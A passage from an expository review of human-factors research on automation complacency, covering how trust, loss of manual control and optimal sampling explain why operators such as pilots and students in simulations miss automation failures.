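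If one failure cancels 20 successes, trust can grow only when automation is right more than about 95 percent of the time. Airliner equipment easily meets that standard, but the MATB routine failed on two of every 16 malfunctions even at its best. Participants who noticed those failures should have trusted it less over time. However, the figure of 20 comes from one simulation, and a wrong diagnosis is harder to overlook than a displaced pointer.

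Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even if it made no difference to how the simulated plant performed. Otherwise, trust changed very little with experience. There is therefore better evidence that failures reduce trust than that a long run of success keeps building it.

### Whether trust reduces checking

In the last of Lee's four experiments, operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it. Muir and Moray found the same inverse relationship between trust and checking. But FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, lists a 2021 attempt to repeat their study as failed, with data patterns inconsistent with the original. The mismatch may concern other parts of their theory, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on their result.

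Lee's best-known result is that operators tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than their own ability. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias accounted for between 61 and 87 percent of the variation in use. Such models also draw on what the person did on the previous trial, so part of the fit comes from people repeating their earlier choices. Use doesn't show how closely people monitor automation, since someone can leave an autopilot on all day while checking it constantly.

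In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007), participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures, including a single automation failure in three sessions. As reliability increased, trust rose and monitoring got worse. This could happen even if trust had no effect on monitoring, because a more reliable system fails less often, and rarer failures may be harder to catch. A better test is whether the people who trusted the system more also monitored it worse. Bailey and Scerbo found that relationship only when they pooled their two experiments. Reliability varied in both, so it may also explain part of the relationship.

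In 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the MATB comparison of constant and variable reliability and asked participants how much they trusted the automation. They reproduced the effects of reliability on monitoring, but participants under constant reliability did not report higher trust. This result is hard to reconcile with the trust account, because monitoring differed between the conditions while trust apparently did not.

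In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, too, students' checking did not change significantly over the session as their trust increased. Students who had seen an early failure checked 97.4 percent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis while their trust recovered. The other students checked 92.0 percent while their trust rose.

### What a questionnaire can measure

A defender of the trust account can reply that questionnaires do not capture the trust that guides behaviour. Manzey and colleagues asked students a single question about how much they trusted the aid, before each half-hour block and at the end. The answer may be a poor guide to what a person assumes while busy with something else. People also use rating scales differently, so one person's seven may be another's nine. This affects comparisons between people more than comparisons of the same person over time, which may be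 why Lee, who followed operators from trial to trial, found closer links than Bailey and Scerbo did.

These criticisms of the questionnaires are fair, but the theory still has a problem. If researchers infer that people trusted the automation whenever they failed to check it, trust just means not checking, and explains no more than the old coding definition of complacency did. To support the theory, researchers need to measure trust separately from monitoring and show that it predicts monitoring. Trust ratings do predict monitoring in some experiments, but not in others.

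### Why an unchanging routine might do more harm

People caught 33 percent of failures when the automation's reliability was constant and 82 percent when it varied, although both groups faced the same number of failures on average. This difference is especially hard to explain by trust. One possible explanation is that failures reduce trust more than successes restore it, so ten minutes of low reliability would lower trust in the variable routine and the next ten minutes of high reliability would not fully restore it. But some of the constant group had low reliability in every ten-minute period, and they still monitored about as poorly as those whose routine was consistently more reliable.

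Langer's theory deals with this more easily. She used the term premature cognitive commitment for an impression that people accept uncritically because nothing makes it seem important at the time. They fall back on that impression when they meet the same thing again, even if it now matters. Langer thought routine, repetition and extremes of workload encourage this, and Singh and colleagues point out that all three can occur in an automated cockpit. On this view, people have a reason to revise their first impression if a routine keeps changing, but not if it stays the same, whether it is good or mediocre.

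The two MATB groups that Parasuraman and colleagues tested diverged only after some time under automation. This delay is compatible with the idea that operators' impression of the automation hardens over time, but any gradual learning could produce it. The constant group's failure to catch up after the breakdown is better evidence, since a hardened impression should be slow to change.

A single early failure had a lasting effect on the students in Manzey and colleagues' study, which also supports Langer. Two groups saw the same 20 correct diagnoses, but the group that began with a wrong one was still checking more closely two hours later. Their first experience seems to have set a habit that later successes did not undo. This does not show that the students held a fixed belief about the aid, however, because they may have learned a more thorough way of checking and kept to it.

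### The first failure

If a clean record encourages people to stop checking, they should handle a system's first failure worse than later ones, which researchers call the first-failure effect. Manzey and colleagues tested this by ending every student's session with a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted the wrong diagnosis (20 percent), compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail (5 percent). With only 11 errors, the size of the difference is uncertain. Thackray and Touchstone's students showed a similar pattern. The computer aid clearly slowed their responses only at its first failure.

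The constant group in the MATB did not show this pattern. They met their first failures within ten minutes but kept missing most of the others for the rest of the experiment. Differences in feedback between the two simulations probably explain at least some of the contrast. In the life-support simulation, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so students found out that the diagnosis was wrong, but MATB participants had no such signal.

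In theory, a longer faultless run should also make the first failure more dangerous. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, six of 22 students accepted the wrong diagnosis when it followed five correct ones, and three of 22 when it followed 20. The difference is too small to mean much, but it is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Bailey and Scerbo, however, found that monitoring got worse with experience. An experiment lasting a few hours cannot settle how years of faultless performance affect a pilot.

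### People who may be prone to complacency

Singh and colleagues suspected that people bring different attitudes to automation. They called this complacency potential and distinguished it from complacent behaviour. An overconfident pilot might monitor well until high workload, fatigue, unfamiliar equipment or poor communication combined with this attitude to cause a lapse.

To measure it, they developed the Complacency Potential Rating Scale from the answers of 139 students. The questionnaire has 16 scored statements about everyday automation, such as cash machines, medical scanners and automatic landing systems. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, for a total between 16 and 80. The students averaged about 58. When 44 of them answered again three months later, their scores were similar (a correlation of 0.87), so the scale seems to measure something fairly stable.

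Some of the published statistics do not fit together. Singh and colleagues reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 for the whole scale, which would mean that people answered the different statements very consistently. But the largest factor in their analysis had an eigenvalue of 3.05, meaning that it accounted for only 19 percent of the variation among the 16 statements. For k statements and a largest eigenvalue of λ,

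maximum alpha = [k / (k − 1)] × (1 − 1/λ),

which here gives 0.72. One of the two figures is probably wrong, and 0.72 would make the scale respectable but much less precise.

In *Individual Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (1993), the same three researchers tested whether scores predict monitoring by giving 24 non-pilots simulated flight tasks. Among high scorers, those with higher scores detected fewer automation failures, with a correlation of −0.42. If half the participants counted as high scorers, that correlation comes from 12 people and has a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.80 to 0.20, so it could easily be due to chance.

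The scale did worse when high and low scorers were compared. Under constant reliability, high scorers detected 53.4 percent of failures and low scorers 18.7 percent, the opposite of what a measure of complacency should predict. Perhaps people who trust more readily also change their minds more readily when a system performs badly. But the groups were so small that a few unusual participants could have produced this result.

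Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, thought the original scale was out of date. Its questions covered video recorders and library card catalogues, and it mostly measured trust in devices, whereas researchers had come to see complacency as a failure to monitor when busy. Merritt and colleagues therefore wrote ten new statements about workload and monitoring and gave them to 475 people online. The answers formed two scales. The scale for attitudes to using automation to lighten workload correlated moderately with the original scale, but the scale for attitudes to monitoring did not correlate with it.

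Only the monitoring scale was related to how often people said they would check automation in hypothetical situations. The correlation was −0.42, coincidentally the same as the 1993 figure. The sample was far larger this time, but the result is weaker evidence about behaviour because people reported both their attitudes and their likely actions in the same survey. Someone who says that monitoring matters will naturally also say that they would monitor. The separation between the two questionnaires may be the more useful finding, since it suggests that trusting machines and being unwilling to watch them are different dispositions.

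### Two models of how complacency develops

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey combined these ideas into an "integrated model". In this model, a person's complacency potential, their workload, and the automation's reliability and consistency together affect how much attention the person gives to checking. Someone paying less attention may skip a check, or look at a reading without taking it in. Two feedback loops change what the person does next time.

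The first loop runs when a person skips a check and no apparent harm follows. The saved effort rewards skipping the next check too. Manzey and colleagues compare this to "learned carelessness", a term from the work of Luedtke and Moebus. Because the reward comes from not checking, the loop can strengthen without any new evidence about how good the automation is. The second loop runs when the person experiences a failure and starts checking more again. Each failure has a much larger effect than each success, but very reliable automation rarely fails, and a careless monitor may not notice when it does.

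Manzey and colleagues' results support the second loop better than the first. One failure made students check more for the rest of the session, but a run of 20 successes did not significantly reduce how many of the necessary checks they made. In an earlier experiment with 56 students, those with an aid checked fewer readings over time, but they mostly skipped readings that were helpful but not necessary. They still checked more than 90 percent of the necessary ones, which looks more like efficiency than carelessness. These students had been trained to verify the aid's diagnoses, and a laboratory session may be too short for that habit to wear off.

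The integrated model is also hard to refute. It has one loop that reduces checking and another that increases it, and it does not specify in advance how strong either is. So it could explain either more or less checking after a record of both success and failure.

Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000), in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, had already built a model that runs as a computer program and so makes definite predictions. It is a network of simple units that learns by strengthening or weakening the connections between them. The model reproduced the complacency effect, the effect of task complexity, and the difference between constant and variable reliability. If complacency is learned this way, people whose gauges almost never need a response learn not to respond to them, whatever they think of the automation.

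That would explain why trust ratings and monitoring so often don't change together. It does not prove that trust is irrelevant, because Farrell and Lewandowsky were reproducing results they already knew, and a different model might fit them equally well. But their network also reproduced the improvement in monitoring that follows when people occasionally take back manual control. A learning account predicts this improvement because people practise responding again. The improvement is harder to explain by trust, since a few minutes of doing a task by hand gives nobody a reason to think the automation has become less reliable.

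## What an operator loses by not being in control

Attention and trust both affect how closely people check an automated system, but even someone who checks constantly and trusts nothing could miss a failure because they are not in control. A person in control acts on the system, expects a certain response and can notice when the response is wrong, while a person who only watches sees the response without having given the command. Engineers call this cycle of acting, observing and correcting a control loop, and researchers describe someone who has handed the cycle to a machine as "out of the loop".

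### A control that slowly weakens

Suppose that when a pilot turns the control wheel by u degrees, the aircraft rolls at r degrees a second, and that

r = k × u.

Turning the wheel 10 degrees normally produces a roll of 5 degrees a second. A fault then gradually reduces this to 3 degrees a second, so the pilot has to turn the wheel almost 17 degrees to get the usual roll. The pilot can notice the fault both from the aircraft's sluggish response and from having to move the wheel further.

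An autopilot with the same fault moves the controls further until the aircraft rolls at 5 degrees a second, so anyone watching the roll sees a normal turn. A gauge might show how far the controls have moved, but the watcher would have to look at it during the turn and remember what is usual for that kind of turn. Looking at the roll more often would not help, because the fault is in k, and finding it requires knowing both the control movement u and the roll rate r. Van den Eijkel quotes the psychologist Donald Norman, who imagined a pilot in a similar position remarking aloud on having to correct the aircraft more and more, whereas an ordinary autopilot makes the same corrections without reporting them.

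### People at the stick and people watching

Researchers have tested this with tracking tasks, in which a person uses a stick to keep a mark on target while the experimenter changes how the mark responds. Ephrath and Young (1981), in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, compared three groups. Active participants controlled the mark, and passive participants watched an active participant's errors on a screen. A third group moved a stick they believed controlled the mark, while the screen replayed someone else's errors.

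According to van den Eijkel, active participants noticed a change in about one second, and passive participants took three to five times as long. Both groups saw the same errors, so a worse display cannot explain the delay. Participants who moved a stick that had no effect took only about 50 percent longer than active participants, but in a follow-up experiment they did no better than people who just watched. It is therefore unclear whether hand movement alone helps.

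Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel studied the question in more detail at the University of Illinois. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, tested five student pilots, who used a joystick to make a cursor follow a moving target. Leaving aside a random disturbance, the cursor's speed in each direction was

speed = (1 − a) × stick position + a × (stick position added up over time).

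Normally a was 0.3, so the cursor's speed depended mostly on how far the student pushed the stick. The simulated fault raised a to 0.9. The cursor then kept gathering speed as long as the student held the stick to one side, and the student had to push the other way early to stop it. In half the conditions, an autopilot did the tracking and the student only watched for faults. Wickens and Kessel adjusted the autopilot so that its usual error matched each student's.

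The students noticed faults considerably faster when they were in control. Wickens and Kessel described them as only slightly less accurate when in control, based on an index that combines hits and false alarms. But with no other task to do, the students caught an average of 48 percent of faults when controlling and 69 percent when watching, with similar false-alarm rates. A detection counted as a hit only if it came within six seconds, after which the system returned to normal. The experiment therefore doesn't show that being in control made people miss fewer faults.

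Wickens and Kessel attributed the students' quick detection of faults to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving. After a fault, the students began moving the stick faster to keep the cursor on target, which gave them a cue that the display did not. They detected faults at an especially high rate in the first second or two, when this cue was new.

*Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on failure detection, describes a later experiment that complicates this explanation. Kessel and Wickens compared a joystick that resisted the hand with one that moved freely. They expected failure detection to be worse without the resistance, but it was not. People can still feel where their hand is on a free-moving stick, and they know what they meant the cursor to do. That knowledge may matter more than the force against the hand.

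### Practice in controlling helps later monitoring

The five students had alternated between controlling and watching, so they could use what they learned in one role in the other. In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens therefore divided 18 university students into separate groups. One group controlled for three days and then watched for three. Another did the reverse, and a third watched throughout.

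This time the people in control were both faster and more accurate, even with no other task. On a combined score for speed and accuracy, their advantage was about five times as large as in the first experiment. The monitors did about as well as before, so almost all of the increase came from better performance by the people at the stick. Kessel and Wickens suggested that the earlier students had learned to rely on the display while watching, and then paid too little attention to their hands when controlling.

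Practice in controlling also made people better monitors. People who switched to monitoring after three days of controlling detected faults better than beginners did. General familiarity with the laboratory cannot easily explain this, because the group that only monitored had just as much exposure and did not improve over its second three days. People who monitored first had a small advantage when they began controlling, but it was not statistically reliable and disappeared by the second day.

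The benefit for monitoring had a p-value just below 0.05 and came from comparing two groups of six, so the finding needs more support. If it is right, being out of the loop has two separate disadvantages. A monitor lacks the information that comes from acting on the system at that moment, and a monitor who has never controlled the system also lacks knowledge of how it responds, which Kessel and Wickens called an internal model. Kessel and Wickens (1982) also reported in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* that monitors with manual experience relied on different visual cues from those without it, apparently because they had learned what to look for.

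### Understanding the situation after a failure

A tracking fault changes how a control responds, but many automated jobs consist of making decisions. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a car navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions. Later papers sometimes incorrectly cite this as a study of pilots.

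Endsley and Kiris varied how much of the decision-making an expert system did, from none to all of it. At the levels in between, the system gave advice, acted only with the person's consent, or acted unless the person objected. When the system failed, people who had been out of the loop took longer to make decisions and had lower situation awareness. The loss of awareness was greatest under full automation. People still knew the basic facts but understood less of what the information meant.

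That pattern suggests that people had looked at the display but done less with what they saw. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. However, they measured how quickly people made decisions after the expert system failed, not how quickly people noticed the failure. Someone can spot a failure immediately and still need time to work out what to do.

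In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) connected this loss of understanding with the generation effect, people's tendency to remember things better when they produce them themselves. An operator who chose the last three turns should remember them better than one who watched a computer choose them. But Wickens also reported that when he and his colleagues combined studies of different degrees of automation, situation awareness fell only weakly as automation increased. Lower situation awareness was associated with worse performance after failures, but this does not prove that it caused the worse performance.

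### Bainbridge's argument about unused skill

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Her argument has four premises:

1. Designers automate what they can, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it cannot cope.
2. People are bad at watching for long periods when almost nothing happens.
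3. Skill at running a process fades without use, including the ability to think through what the process is doing.
4. An operator has to take over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

Better automation therefore leaves operators less practised for the occasions when they are needed most. Bainbridge added that the automatic plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

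Kessel and Wickens' transfer result is consistent with Bainbridge's claim about those former manual operators. It doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, because their students began monitoring immediately after three days of practice. The third premise also needs qualifying for pilots, because the pilots Casner and colleagues tested had kept their hand-flying skill better than the cognitive skills that go with it. Much of Bainbridge's argument is about taking over control rather than noticing failures, so that part could be correct even if operators detected every failure immediately.

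### When control hides the fault

Manual control also takes up attention, and people's own corrections can hide a fault. In the wheel example, if a pilot gradually turns the wheel further without thinking about it, the aircraft still rolls normally, and only the position of the pilot's hands indicates the fault. Wickens and Kessel cited evidence that people are less sensitive to the felt position of their limbs than to what they see, particularly when the two conflict. Two of the Delft pilots seem to have corrected for ice in this way until the aircraft began to stall.

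The same process may explain why the five students detected faults fast but caught fewer of them when controlling. After the first second or two, their corrections had reduced the visible error, so anyone who had missed the early cue felt in the hands had less to see. The autopilot in that experiment did not adapt to the fault, so the error stayed on the screen for the person monitoring. Many real autopilots would have corrected some of it, so the experiment probably made monitoring easier than it is in an aircraft.

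*Detection by Pilots of System Failures during Instrument Landings* (Ephrath and Curry, 1977) reports the clearest advantage of monitoring over manual control. Fifteen professional pilots made simulated landings in which the guidance could fail sideways or vertically. They missed some failures in the direction they were controlling by hand, but none in a direction the autopilot controlled. Their workload was lowest when they only monitored.

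Workload may not be the whole reason. The pilots steered by a symbol showing the attitude they should hold, and in a sideways failure this guidance led them about 1.25 degrees off course over 100 seconds. Because the aircraft still responded normally to the controls, a pilot could follow the symbol perfectly and feel nothing unusual while drifting away from the runway. Wickens and Kessel pointed out that pilots therefore probably got little or no information about the fault through their hands.

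William Rouse proposed in 1981 that controlling a system helps a person detect a failure when it provides direct cues to the failure and leaves enough spare attention to use them. Gawron finds that this plausibly reconciles the tracking and landing experiments. It is also a reasonable summary of the Delft results, but it was fitted to existing findings. A proper test would vary the type of fault and the workload independently in the same aircraft.

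Being out of the loop still requires attention. Gawron describes a 1980 experiment in which Wickens and Kessel gave people a second task. Mental arithmetic made people who were monitoring worse at detecting faults, while a second tracking task did not. For people in control, extra tracking was more harmful than arithmetic, so automation had changed which tasks interfered with detection.

### Separating control from attention and trust

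The three explanations overlap in a cockpit, where a pilot may be busy, trusting of the automation and out of the loop at once. A suitable experiment could distinguish them, and the table shows the results to expect if each were the only cause of missed failures.

| Test | Competing tasks | Trust | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor has no other task | Good detection | Poor if trust is high | Poor detection |
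| The monitor knows that faults are frequent | Poor if other tasks compete | Good detection | Poor detection |
| The fault looks and feels the same in either role | Worse under automation | Worse under automation | No difference |
| The monitor has practised controlling | No benefit | No benefit | Better detection |

Competing tasks and trust make it hard to explain why Kessel and Wickens' monitors did worse than the people in control, since they did worse even with nothing else to do. A fault occurred about every 30 seconds, they had been told to find as many as possible, and each trial lasted only two and a half minutes, so they had little reason to trust the system and little time to become bored. Their improvement after manual practice also fits the loss-of-control explanation, although learning to respond to faults could produce it too.

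Loss of control cannot, however, explain the complacency effect in the MATB experiment. The gauge task gave people the same information with or without the automated routine, and they did it almost perfectly when it was their only task. The tracking experiments therefore cannot show how large the effect would be for a pilot watching engine gauges.

Air traffic control falls somewhere between the two. In Metzger and Parasuraman's study, controllers who were only monitoring were late to detect conflicts in heavy traffic but not in moderate traffic, so not being in control is not enough by itself to delay detection. With fewer aircraft on the screen, a controller may be able to work out the situation by looking, but in heavy traffic there may not be time to reconstruct what an active controller would already know.

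## Whether looking less often is a mistake

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a person can monitor as well as possible and still miss failures, so a miss alone is no evidence of complacency. Explanations based on attention, trust or loss of control all treat a missed failure as a sign of poor monitoring. Moray, who had studied trust with both Lee and Muir, came to doubt this.

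### Moray and Inagaki's argument

People can look closely at only one thing at a time, so a pilot checking the engine gauges is not watching the altitude, the route or other traffic. A system that rarely fails needs fewer checks than one that fails often, provided the failures are equally serious. The best way to monitor a very reliable system is therefore to look at it only occasionally. Even a pilot or controller who does this perfectly will miss any failure that ends, or does its damage, between looks.

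If this is right, researchers cannot identify complacency by counting misses. They have to compare how often the person looked with the optimal monitoring rate, which is how often an ideal observer would look given the failure rates, the consequences of a miss and the other tasks. In a 2003 paper, Moray called people complacent if they look less often than the optimal rate, sceptical if they look more often, and "eutactic" if they look about as often as they should. A sceptical pilot will catch more autopilot failures than a eutactic one, but only by neglecting something else. If researchers scored only detected failures, they would rate the sceptical pilot as the best monitor.

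Moray and Inagaki also thought it was unfair to call behaviour complacent. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they wrote that doing so is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design.

The argument is valid, and it undermines any study that infers complacency from missed failures alone. But it shows only that an ideal monitor would miss some failures. The people in the experiments may still have missed far more than an ideal monitor would, and to find out, researchers have to work out how often an ideal monitor would look.

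### Senders's dials

According to the sampling theorem, if a display shows a signal with no frequencies above W cycles a second, readings taken 2W times a second are enough to reconstruct the signal completely. If a pointer's fastest swings take ten seconds, W is 0.1, and someone who reads it every five seconds in principle misses nothing. If its fastest swings take 100 seconds, a reading every 50 seconds is enough.

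In 1964 the psychologist John Senders published a test of whether people look at dials in this way. Participants watched several dials whose pointers moved at different speeds, and had to detect when a pointer crossed a limit. They looked more often at the faster dials, as the theorem implies they should. Eisma (2021), in *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction*, reports that a repeat of the experiment with modern eye-tracking equipment closely matched Senders's results. People can evidently adjust how often they look to how fast things change, which gives some support to the view that operators monitor sensibly.

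However, the theorem is a poor guide to supervising automation. It assumes that the observer wants to know everything the pointer did, but a pilot mostly needs to know whether the reading is dangerous. It also leaves out the time and attention that looking takes. A sudden fault has no characteristic speed, so under the theorem a gauge that has barely moved for 100 hours seems to need almost no checking until it fails.

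Eisma found that looking also depended on how much a dial stood out and how much effort it took to scan the display. Christopher Wickens had included both influences in a model known as SEEV, for salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its simplest form, the pull of any place on a person's attention is

pull = salience − effort + expectancy + value,

with a weight on each term. Expectancy is how often new information appears there, and value is how much that information matters to the task. Senders's dials differed mainly in expectancy. Reliable automation has low expectancy because it so rarely does anything unexpected, but the value of noticing a failure may be as high as ever.

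An ideal monitor would choose where to look based on expectancy and value. A pilot who neglects a gauge because it is dim is not monitoring well, even if the neglect is natural. It is harder to say whether effort should influence where a pilot looks, because looking across the cockpit takes time away from other instruments.

### What the optimal rate depends on

A simple model shows how cost and reliability combine. Suppose that each look costs k, that failures occur at random at a rate of λ per second, and that every second of undetected failure costs c. Someone who looks every T seconds pays k/T per second for looking. On average a failure begins halfway between two looks and goes unseen for T/2 seconds, which in the long run costs λcT/2 per second. The total is

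cost per second = k/T + λcT/2,

and it is lowest when

T = √(2k/λc).

The table gives the best interval when k and c are both 1, meaning that a look is weighted the same as one second of undetected failure.

| Failure rate | Best interval between looks | Looks for each failure | Failures found within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 85 seconds | 42 | 71% |
| One in 10 hours | 4.5 minutes | 134 | 22% |
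| One in 100 hours | 14 minutes | 424 | 7% |

An ideal monitor of the most reliable system would find 93 percent of its failures more than a minute after they occurred. An experimenter who counted responses after one minute as misses would call this monitor extremely complacent, which is the mistake that Moray and Inagaki warned against.

But under this model, greater reliability justifies only a limited reduction in looking. Because of the square root, making failures 100 times rarer makes the best interval between looks only ten times longer. Someone who responds by looking 100 times less often is complacent by this standard. If failures become 100 times rarer but each undetected second does 100 times as much harm, the best interval does not change.

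In the model, the person knows the failure rate, every look reveals any failure, every look takes the same effort, and harm grows steadily until the person notices the failure. None of this is quite true in a cockpit. A wrong altitude is more dangerous near the ground, and a pilot who has never seen a particular system fail cannot tell whether it fails once in 1,000 hours or once in 10,000.

The assumption about harm makes a particularly large difference. In the MATB, a displaced pointer reset itself after ten seconds, and the participant either caught it or did not. Suppose that a fault lasts D seconds and that missing it costs a fixed amount L. Someone who looks every T seconds, where T is longer than D, catches a share D/T of the faults. Then

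cost per second = k/T + λL(1 − D/T) = λL + (k − λLD)/T.

If λLD is greater than k, it is best to look more and more often until T equals D, when the person catches every failure, but if λLD is smaller than k, it is best never to look. With two automation failures every ten minutes, as in the MATB's high-reliability condition, looking is worthwhile if a miss is worse than 30 looks. With seven failures, a miss need only be worse than about nine looks. An ideal monitor would therefore catch all of the failures or none of them, and catching a third would be a poor compromise. An intermediate rate may be best, however, if each look does more harm as the person takes more time from the other tasks.

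### An optimal rate for the MATB

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to work out the optimal rate of looking for the MATB and compare it with the eye movements of the 24 people in their repeat of the 1993 experiment. They assumed that a person can look once per second and has to divide these looks among the gauges, the tracking task and the fuel task. To measure how badly people do at a task when they neglect it, they had people look at one window at fixed intervals, timed by a metronome. On this basis, the best strategy was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the tracking task every 1.5 seconds and the fuel task every 8.5 seconds.

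The best strategy was almost identical at high and low reliability because Bagheri and Jamieson scored misses as the share of failures that a person missed. Missing both of two failures therefore counted as much as missing all of seven. Each of the rarer failures had three and a half times the weight, which cancelled out its rarity. If every missed failure counts the same, the case for looking gets weaker as reliability rises.

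The group whose automation stayed highly reliable looked at the gauges significantly less than the other groups, and its looking was the furthest from the optimum. It improved with time, and by the eighth of 12 ten-minute blocks it was looking about as efficiently as the others. Bagheri and Jamieson count this improvement as evidence against complacency, which should grow as people get used to a reliable system. This argument is not very convincing, because by Moray's definition someone is complacent for as long as they look too seldom, even if they later improve. The group's detection rate also stayed below that of the others even after its looking had recovered, so looking too seldom may not have been its only problem.

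In this repeat, only the group with constant high reliability did badly. The group with constant low reliability detected significantly more failures, whereas in 1993 the equivalent subgroups had not differed significantly. The newer result better fits the idea that looking less often is a sensible way to save effort, since people looked more when the automation failed more often.

Looking at the gauges less often seems not to have helped people with their other tasks, which counts against the idea that it was a sensible use of attention. In both experiments, the people who monitored the gauges worst were no better at tracking or fuel management than the people who monitored them well. If extra looks would have done almost no harm to the other tasks, an ideal monitor would have made them. The only remaining benefit of looking less often is reduced mental effort, which matters to the person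 doing the monitoring but is hard to weigh against a missed engine fault.

### A task with known checks

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin looked for a task in which researchers could say beforehand how much checking was enough. They used AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system from the trust experiments, in which an alarm reports each fault and an aid diagnoses it. The readings that would confirm or contradict the diagnosis stay hidden until the person clicks on them, and each then appears for ten seconds. The computer therefore records exactly which readings the person opened before accepting the diagnosis.

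For each fault, the researchers worked out which readings a person needed to verify the diagnosis beyond doubt. The simplest faults needed two readings, harder ones three or four, and the hardest two readings and two trial adjustments to the system. The researchers counted doing the full set as eutactic, Moray's term, and doing any less as complacent.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested 24 engineering students and excluded one who had ignored the instructions. While the aid was still giving correct diagnoses, the students opened an average of 60 percent of the relevant readings. When it later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 percent of them accepted it. These students had opened 49 percent of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 89 percent for the students who caught the mistake. A count of misses alone could not have shown this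 link between checking less and missing the failure.

The 56 students in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues opened most of the necessary readings but skipped more when checking was more work. They completed 98 percent of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91 percent for the hardest. Those whose aid also carried out the repair tended to skip the trial adjustments, which took the most time. People would behave this way if they were weighing the effort each check took.

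Weighing whether a check is worthwhile explains much less of what happened when the aid made its first mistake. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted its wrong diagnosis (36 to 50 percent, depending on the version of the aid). Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Eleven of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

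These 11 students were not complacent in Moray's sense, because they had looked at everything the standard required. But he was defending people who miss a failure because they were reasonably looking elsewhere, so his argument does not excuse these students. The students who caught the mistake had spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who accepted it had spent their usual time. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the second group had looked without taking in what they saw, as people had apparently done with superimposed displays. The timing is weak evidence for this, because anyone who notices a contradiction will pause over it.

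The experiment with 88 students tested the suspicion more directly. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (*Misuse of automation*) stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, then asked what the student had checked and seen. Eleven students had accepted it, and six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of these could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three remembered a nitrogen flow as normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only one student accepted the diagnosis knowing that the readings contradicted it, and he could give no clear reason. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling their checks.

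### What people do after a failure

If people are saving effort sensibly when they check less, a failure should make them check more, because it shows that failures are more likely than they had thought. One early wrong diagnosis did make students check more in the 88-student experiment.

Bahner and colleagues found that students who had seen an alarm fail in training later checked the system's readings more often, but did not check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. During training, half of the students had twice seen the alarm fail to report a fault, while the other half had only heard that failures might occur. Later, when the system seemed to be running normally, the first group opened about 19 readings a minute and the second about 14. At the first missed alarm of the test, 18 percent of the first group overlooked the fault, compared with 80 percent of the second. By the next missed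 alarm the rates were 18 and 22 percent, so the second group had apparently learned from a single failure what the first had learned in training.

An earlier experiment by the same group found the reverse. Wrong diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more carefully, but did not make them watch more closely for faults the alarm missed. People seem to judge each function of a machine by its own record. An ideal monitor would do the same if the functions failed independently, so this is some of the best evidence that operators divide their checking sensibly.

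When the Berlin group tested 32 students after more than 20 hours awake, the students were more careful with the aid than they were by day, and let their performance on a secondary task drop instead. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that people skip checks to save effort, because they should then skip more of them when effort is hardest. The students may have known that they were prone to mistakes and decided to protect the most important task. That would still be sensible, but it involves more than saving effort.

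### Whether AutoCAMS answers Moray

AutoCAMS comes close to providing the standard that Moray and Inagaki said was missing. The researchers worked out what it takes to verify a diagnosis, but not whether every diagnosis is worth verifying. They told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses before accepting them. A student who skipped a check was therefore not following the instructions, but might still have been looking as often as an ideal monitor would. The measure also cannot detect a sceptic, because nobody can open more than 100 percent of the necessary readings.

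A rough calculation shows how much the two standards can differ. In the 56-student experiment, the aid was wrong once in 19 diagnoses. Students with the most automated version took about 21 seconds from the alarm to the correct repair order, including any checking. If a full check takes 20 seconds, checking all 19 diagnoses takes more than six minutes and prevents one wrong repair. A wrong repair wasted 60 seconds, and the student still had to keep the system stable and find the real fault. Checking every time is worthwhile only if these consequences are worse than six minutes of checking. They obviously would be for a crew running short of oxygen, but less obviously for a student who received €70 for completing the study.

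Pilots are also instructed to make specific checks, such as altitude callouts. The pilots in Casner and Schooler's simulator monitored too little by that standard. But required checks are not necessarily optimal, and none of these experiments establishes the optimal monitoring rate for a cockpit.

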